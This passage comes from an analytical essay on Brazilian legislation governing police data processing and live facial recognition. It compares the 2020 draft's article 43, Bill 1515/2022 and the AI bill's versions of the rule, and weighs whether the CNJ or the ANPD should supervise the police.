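Some of these problems have legal remedies. A statute could require police to confirm that a warrant is still valid, a person to compare the faces, and cities to publish their errors. Supporters of regulation can fairly point out that about two thirds of the known wrongful detentions in São Paulo came from bad record-keeping, which would cause wrongful arrests even without cameras. But a forgotten warrant is much more likely to lead to an arrest when 50,000 cameras are scanning for the person it names.

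Supporters of a ban reply that the scanning itself is harmful, because people who know that the police can identify them may stay away from a protest. A court order aimed at a fugitive does not remove that effect on everyone else in the crowd. Supporters also argue that Brazilian courts may not enforce the safeguards. Felipe Freitas, a law professor who also spoke at the 2021 congress, argued that judges often simply approve what the police have done. The public defender Isabel Schprejer gave a related warning about photographs that witnesses use to identify suspects. She said that the courts treated the legal procedure for identifying suspects as a mere recommendation until October 2020, and that software could make an unreliable identification seem objective.

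The Brazilian evidence shows that an arrest warrant alone is a poor safeguard. Anyone who wants to keep article 43's exception would have to require a judge to also approve the operation, including its watchlist, place and duration. The evidence does not settle whether a ban should be permanent, which depends largely on how much one values anonymity in public.

### Who should supervise

Schertel Mendes defended the choice of the CNJ on a panel at the 2021 congress. She shared the panel with Maria Thereza Assis Moura, an STJ judge who was then national inspector of justice, a post within the CNJ. Brito Cruz and Simão published both contributions.

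Schertel Mendes argued mainly that the supervisory authority should be independent. People who had worked on the LGPD wanted an autonomous data protection authority, but President Michel Temer vetoed that version, and the government then created the ANPD inside the Presidency. She said a government may have an interest in particular criminal investigations, so an authority under the president could face a conflict of interest when supervising them. Foreign partners also expect an independent supervisor, and the federal and state prosecutors on the commission were uncomfortable about answering to the executive.

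The CNJ answers to no other body. Its members come from several branches of the courts, the prosecution services and the bar, with others appointed by both houses of Congress. The commission added in its statement that using the CNJ would avoid the cost of a new institution, draw on the council's experience with data protection and produce uniform policies for the whole country.

Assis Moura agreed that the CNJ had relevant experience. In 2020 the CNJ recommended that courts prepare for the LGPD, and in January 2021 it ordered each court to set up a data protection committee and publish information on how it applied the law. She thought the CNJ could help carry out a future criminal data law within the judiciary, but she did not think it could supervise the police. The Constitution gives the CNJ control over the courts' administration and finances and over judges' professional duties, and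 in her view an ordinary law cannot extend that control to police forces.

She also argued that the CNJ would need more staff and a new structure, which undermines the claim that choosing it would save money. She added that the draft gives the new supervisory unit technical and decision-making autonomy, which seems incompatible with the full council's review of the acts of the CNJ's internal bodies.

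ENCCLA reached the same constitutional conclusion and also worried that judges might hesitate to make orders the CNJ disliked, since the CNJ disciplines judges. Under article 63, the CNJ's data protection unit could order the deletion of data if it considered the judge's order for that data unlawful. For example, this could happen after a judge ordered a search engine to hand over the searches made in a certain area on a certain night. ENCCLA noted that Portugal, Italy and Germany exclude courts' judicial work from this kind of supervision.

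Lemos and colleagues warned that the responsibilities of different authorities could overlap. The LGPD already lets the ANPD issue opinions on data processing for policing and requires it to request impact reports, and the draft neither repeals this nor mentions the ANPD. An airport may use the same facial recognition system to speed up boarding, look for people with outstanding warrants and serve the intelligence services, so several authorities could claim a role. Prosecutors also have their own national council, the CNMP, and it is unclear whether the CNJ could supervise them.

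The critics' alternatives differed mainly in who would sit on the supervisory body. ENCCLA proposed an "ANPD Penal", a board with representatives of the courts, prosecutors, the Ministry of Justice and the states' public security departments. That would have given the people who run the police a say in their own supervision. Data Privacy Brasil proposed a national council that would have included civil society as well as the justice system and the different levels of government, but it would have relied more on persuasion than on binding powers.

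Schertel Mendes said the commission had known its proposal was controversial and that Congress should discuss it with the CNJ. She added that an autonomous ANPD would make it easier to reconsider the proposal. In June 2022, President Jair Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure to give the ANPD that autonomy, and Law 15.352 has since made it a regulatory agency.

This removes most of her case against the ANPD. The agency is no longer part of the Presidency, and foreign partners have less reason to doubt its independence. The prosecutors' objection is weaker but still applies, because Brazilian regulatory agencies belong to the executive branch even though they do not take orders from the president. The constitutional objections to the CNJ are as strong as before, and there is a new objection from Smart Sampa. In the case of the man arrested at the clinic, the state's lawyers blamed the national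 warrant database, which the CNJ maintains. They had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but the CNJ could hardly have investigated that complaint impartially.

The ANPD now looks like the better supervisor for the police. A 2022 constitutional amendment, which Assis Moura cites, supports this choice by giving the federal government the power to organise and oversee data protection under the law. But the agency's new status does not by itself give it authority to suspend a police database or approve an automated system. Congress would have to grant those powers and decide whether the CNJ and the CNMP should keep responsibility for data held by courts and prosecutors.

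## What Congress did with the draft, and what reappears in the AI bill

Schertel Mendes hoped in 2021 that a member of Congress would introduce the 2020 draft as a bill, but apparently nobody did. It was still an *anteprojeto*, a draft not yet introduced as a bill, in November 2022, when Azevedo and colleagues compared it with its rival, Bill 1515/2022, for the research centres IRIS and LAPIN. *Indicação 55/2026*, a request for an opinion on the subject from the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, a national lawyers' institute, concerns only Bill 1515/2022.

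The deputy Coronel Armando used the draft's structure for Bill 1515/2022 but removed many of its safeguards. A distinctive phrase from the draft's article 43 was also reused in the first version of the AI bill.

### Bill 1515/2022

Armando introduced the bill in June 2022 with aims much like the commission's. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Congress should shelve the bill because it weakened the commission's draft so much.

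The bill covers all four purposes that the LGPD leaves out, whereas the 2020 draft covers two. It also adds intelligence work, which it does not define. This wider scope would close a gap, but the rules for the added purposes are thin. The bill defines state security as any activity meant to preserve the country's territory, institutions, people and sovereignty. For state security and defence, agencies could rely on their general legal powers and on rules issued by the heads of bodies such as the armed forces and the intelligence agency ABIN. The bill's examples include security at large events, so an agency might try to use these looser rules to scan a street festival.

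The bill is narrower in another respect, because it does not apply to tax authorities, financial regulators or financial intelligence units that have to report suspected crimes. The bill would therefore not regulate COAF's reports, which would address ENCCLA's main complaint about the 2020 draft.

**Surveillance technology.** Armando removed the requirements for a specific law, a regulatory impact analysis and a use policy, along with article 43's limits on live identification. The ANPD could still issue technical opinions and ask for impact reports. Azevedo and colleagues call the result unrestricted permission to use monitoring technology, which is slightly too strong because the bill's general rules would still apply. But those rules allow police to process sensitive data for public security whenever they are complying with a legal duty, which could describe most police work. In criminal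 investigations, police need only follow the law of criminal procedure, which has few rules on data.

The bill's definitions could matter even more for facial recognition. They classify biometric data as *dados cadastrais*, registration details such as a name or address, which the bill exempts from legal secrecy. A police chief or prosecutor could ask a company for its customers' face data without going to a judge. But the bill also adopts the LGPD's definitions, under which biometric data are sensitive and deserve extra protection. Azevedo and colleagues rightly call this incoherent.

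Bill 1515/2022 bans decisions based exclusively on automated processing if they have adverse legal effects on a person or affect them significantly. People can ask for human intervention, and the ANPD can audit systems for accuracy and discrimination. Azevedo and colleagues object that "exclusively" could make the ban useless, since an agency could avoid it by involving a human at any stage. The 2020 draft's ban on coercive measures uses the same word and has the same weakness. But the draft's other safeguards also cover decisions in which humans take part, whereas under the bill an officer could comply by glancing at an alert before making an arrest.

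The bill assigns supervision to the ANPD rather than the CNJ. Azevedo and colleagues did not assess the merits of that choice, but noted that it made more sense after the ANPD gained its autonomy in 2022. The ANPD thus now looks like the better supervisor, but the bill gives it much less to enforce.

Bill 1515/2022 would also do little about the police photographs that Schertel Mendes described. It removes the duty to tell people where their data came from, their right to learn who else received the data, and their right to have excessive data deleted. It lets authorities keep data to transfer to third parties. It drops the duty to bring existing systems up to the new security standards, so facial recognition projects already running would not have to meet them.

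Azevedo and colleagues warn that, under Bill 1515/2022, other countries might still consider Brazil's data protection inadequate, which would also hurt investigators by limiting the exchange of data that the 2020 commission had hoped for.

Deputies could still propose amendments to the bill in April 2026, nearly four years after Armando introduced it, according to the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros. According to the request, the bill would also amend the laws on internet use, organised crime and money laundering, which could increase the sharing of sensitive data. The Chamber does not appear to have voted on the bill since.

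In the meantime, the Ministry of Justice issued Ordinance 961 in June 2025, which sets guidelines for using information technology, including AI, in criminal investigation and public security intelligence. But a later minister can revoke the ordinance, and it cannot replace the specific law that the LGPD calls for. It is also aimed mainly at federal forces, while states and cities run the best-known facial recognition systems.

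### From one commission to the other

The Senate set up the 18-member AI commission in February 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, an STJ judge, chaired it, and Schertel Mendes was again the rapporteur. She and Danilo Doneda were the only members who had also sat on the 2020 commission.

Doneda and Schertel Mendes had worked together for years. At a hearing on the LGPD's first five years, the Justice Ministry adviser Estela Aranha recalled that Doneda, together with Schertel Mendes, had begun the debate on a data protection law at the ministry (transcript in Senado Federal, *3ª Reunião da Comissão de Comunicação e Direito Digital*, 2023).

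The AI commission delivered its text in December 2022, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced it as Bill 2338/2023 the following May. The Senate approved a heavily revised version on 10 December 2024.

The overlap is only two people out of 18, but one of them was responsible for assembling both texts, so ideas could have passed from one to the other. Whether they did has to be judged by comparing the wording.

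### Live identification in three texts

| | 2020 draft, article 43 | AI commission's text, 2022 | Senate's text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Identifying unspecified people in real time and continuously | Continuous remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces | Real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces |
| Law | Authorisation by law | A specific federal law | No separate law |
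| Court | A court decision, though perhaps not on the scanning itself | Court authorisation | Prior authorisation for use in criminal investigations and trials |
| Individualised prosecution | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Permitted purposes | No list | Crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years; victims and missing people; crimes in progress | Investigations and trials; victims, missing people and grave threats; some crimes in progress; fugitives and warrants |
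| Human check | Only under the general rules on automated decisions | Before any action against the person | Required |

The AI commission's clause closely resembles article 43. Both begin with public security activities and require a connection with an *atividade de persecução penal individualizada*, an individualised criminal prosecution activity. Two groups could independently decide to require a law and a court order, but they are much less likely to choose this phrase independently, so the AI commission almost certainly worked from article 43.

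It also fixed some of the article's faults. The law had to be federal, so states could not set their own conditions. The court authorisation more clearly applied to the use of the technology, whereas under article 43 police could argue that an existing arrest warrant was enough. An official also had to review the match before taking any action against the person, which would include stopping them in the street.

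But the permitted purposes are hard to reconcile with the conditions. A search for a missing child may involve no prosecution, and police who see a robbery in progress can hardly wait for a judge's authorization. The specific federal law would have had to resolve this conflict.

The Senate's text instead bans live identification in principle but allows four groups of exceptions that police could use without a separate law. The strictest exception covers criminal investigations and trials. A judge must give reasoned authorisation in advance, there must be reasonable evidence that someone took part in a crime, other means of proof must be unavailable, and the offence must not be minor. These conditions closely follow Brazil's 1996 law on telephone interception, which Schertel Mendes used in 2021 as her main example of how Brazilian law protects secrecy.

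The exception for warrants is far looser. Police may use live identification to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants without a judge's approval for the scanning. They could therefore scan the whole crowd at the hypothetical street festival. Article 43 left room to argue that a judge had to approve such an operation, but the Senate's text largely settles the question in favour of the police.

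This exception would cover much of what police already do with facial recognition, including São Paulo's searches for fugitives. The Senate's text requires officials to review the algorithm's inference about whether two faces belong to the same person. That review would not have helped the man arrested at a São Paulo clinic on an outdated warrant, unless the official who checked the match also checked the warrant. Most of São Paulo's known wrongful detentions were caused by something other than a mistaken match.

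The Senate's version also replaces "continuously" with "in real time", which avoids the argument that a weekend of scanning is too short to count as continuous. But like article 43, it does not cover police who record a crowd and search the footage the next day.

The Chamber may not yet have its own version to compare. Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report in June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. The Senate's text is the latest that either house has approved.

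### Impact assessments, explanations and human review

The AI bill also resembles the 2020 draft in its general safeguards. The AI commission's text requires an impact assessment for high-risk systems and gives people rights to an explanation, to human review and to protection from discrimination. Articles 23 to 26 of the 2020 draft contain versions of all four. The Senate kept these ideas but limited the rights to explanation and review to high-risk systems.

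These similarities are weaker evidence of borrowing because the LGPD already provided for impact reports, reviews of automated decisions, and a right to information about the criteria behind those decisions. Anyone writing a Brazilian AI law in 2022 would probably have started from that law, whether or not they had read the 2020 draft.

The draft's more unusual requirements, an impact analysis for legislators and the CNJ's prior permission for automated decisions, were not kept. The AI bill relies mainly on assessments by the organisations that develop or use a system. It has no general requirement that a supervisor approve each high-risk system in advance.

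The AI bill became stricter on predictions of offending, which the final 2020 draft no longer mentioned. The AI commission classified systems that assess a person's risk of offending as high-risk, and the Senate then banned AI that uses personality traits or past behaviour for that purpose.

### European and American models

The two Brazilian texts may instead resemble each other because both followed foreign models. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than five months after the 2020 commission finished. The proposal therefore cannot explain article 43, but it can explain much of the AI commission's clause.

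The prosecutor Carlos Bruno Ferreira recommended that Brazil follow the approach of the European proposal, which allowed police to use live identification only for listed purposes and normally with prior approval. The AI bill very probably took the terms "remote" and "publicly accessible spaces", and the idea of a list of permitted purposes, from this proposal. The bill's requirement of a connection with an individualised prosecution did not come from the proposal, which contains no such phrase.

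Article 43 resembles a 2020 Washington State law on facial recognition, which restricts ongoing surveillance and real-time identification and generally requires a warrant except in emergencies. The Comissão de Juristas named the state as one of its models. It did not trace article 43 to any particular provision, but the resemblance is close enough to make a link likely.

The EU's 2016 directive on police data is a more general influence. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Bill 1515/2022, which removed most of the 2020 draft's protections, has a similar rule. Both the draft and the bill therefore share features with the directive. A common model can explain why the texts cover the same subjects, but it does not determine how strict they are.

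There is good evidence that the 2020 draft anticipated Schertel Mendes's AI work on live identification, where the AI commission combined the draft's conditions with European exceptions. The evidence is weak for impact assessments and human review. The Senate's 2024 text is also poor evidence of a link, because senators removed the phrase that most clearly connects the two projects.

The wording also does not show who suggested the phrase. Schertel Mendes and Doneda are both obvious candidates, but any other member could have read the published draft. Schertel Mendes could not have linked the two projects in her 2021 talk, because the AI commission did not yet exist.

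### Schertel Mendes's 2026 speech and the bill's progress

Schertel Mendes returned to police facial recognition on 10 August 2026, at a Senate session for Brazil's first National Data Protection Day. The day falls on 17 July each year in honour of the birthday of Doneda, who had died in December 2022. She warned that, depending on how police carried out facial recognition, they might use people's data mistakenly, and a person could wrongly lose their liberty as a result (Senado Federal, *108ª Sessão Especial*, 2026, transcript).

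She presented this as a problem of equality and discrimination, and did not cite a case or propose a rule. She had given a similar warning about liberty in her 2021 talk.

When Mendes listed what Brazil had built since 2018 to protect rights in the digital age, she named the LGPD, the ANPD and a recent law protecting children online, but not the 2020 draft. She linked these to Doneda's values, including people's control over the flow of their data, which was also central to her case for the draft. This shows a continuity of ideas, but she did not say that the AI bill came from the draft.

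She also told the senators that she and others were working hard to get the AI bill through the Chamber. Two months earlier, on 9 June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed a vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that deputies were still drafting the text and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Consulting the Senate is practical because a bill that the Chamber amends has to go back there.

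Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). In early December the Chamber passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets, which Motta welcomed in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. No Chamber vote on the AI bill had been reported by then.
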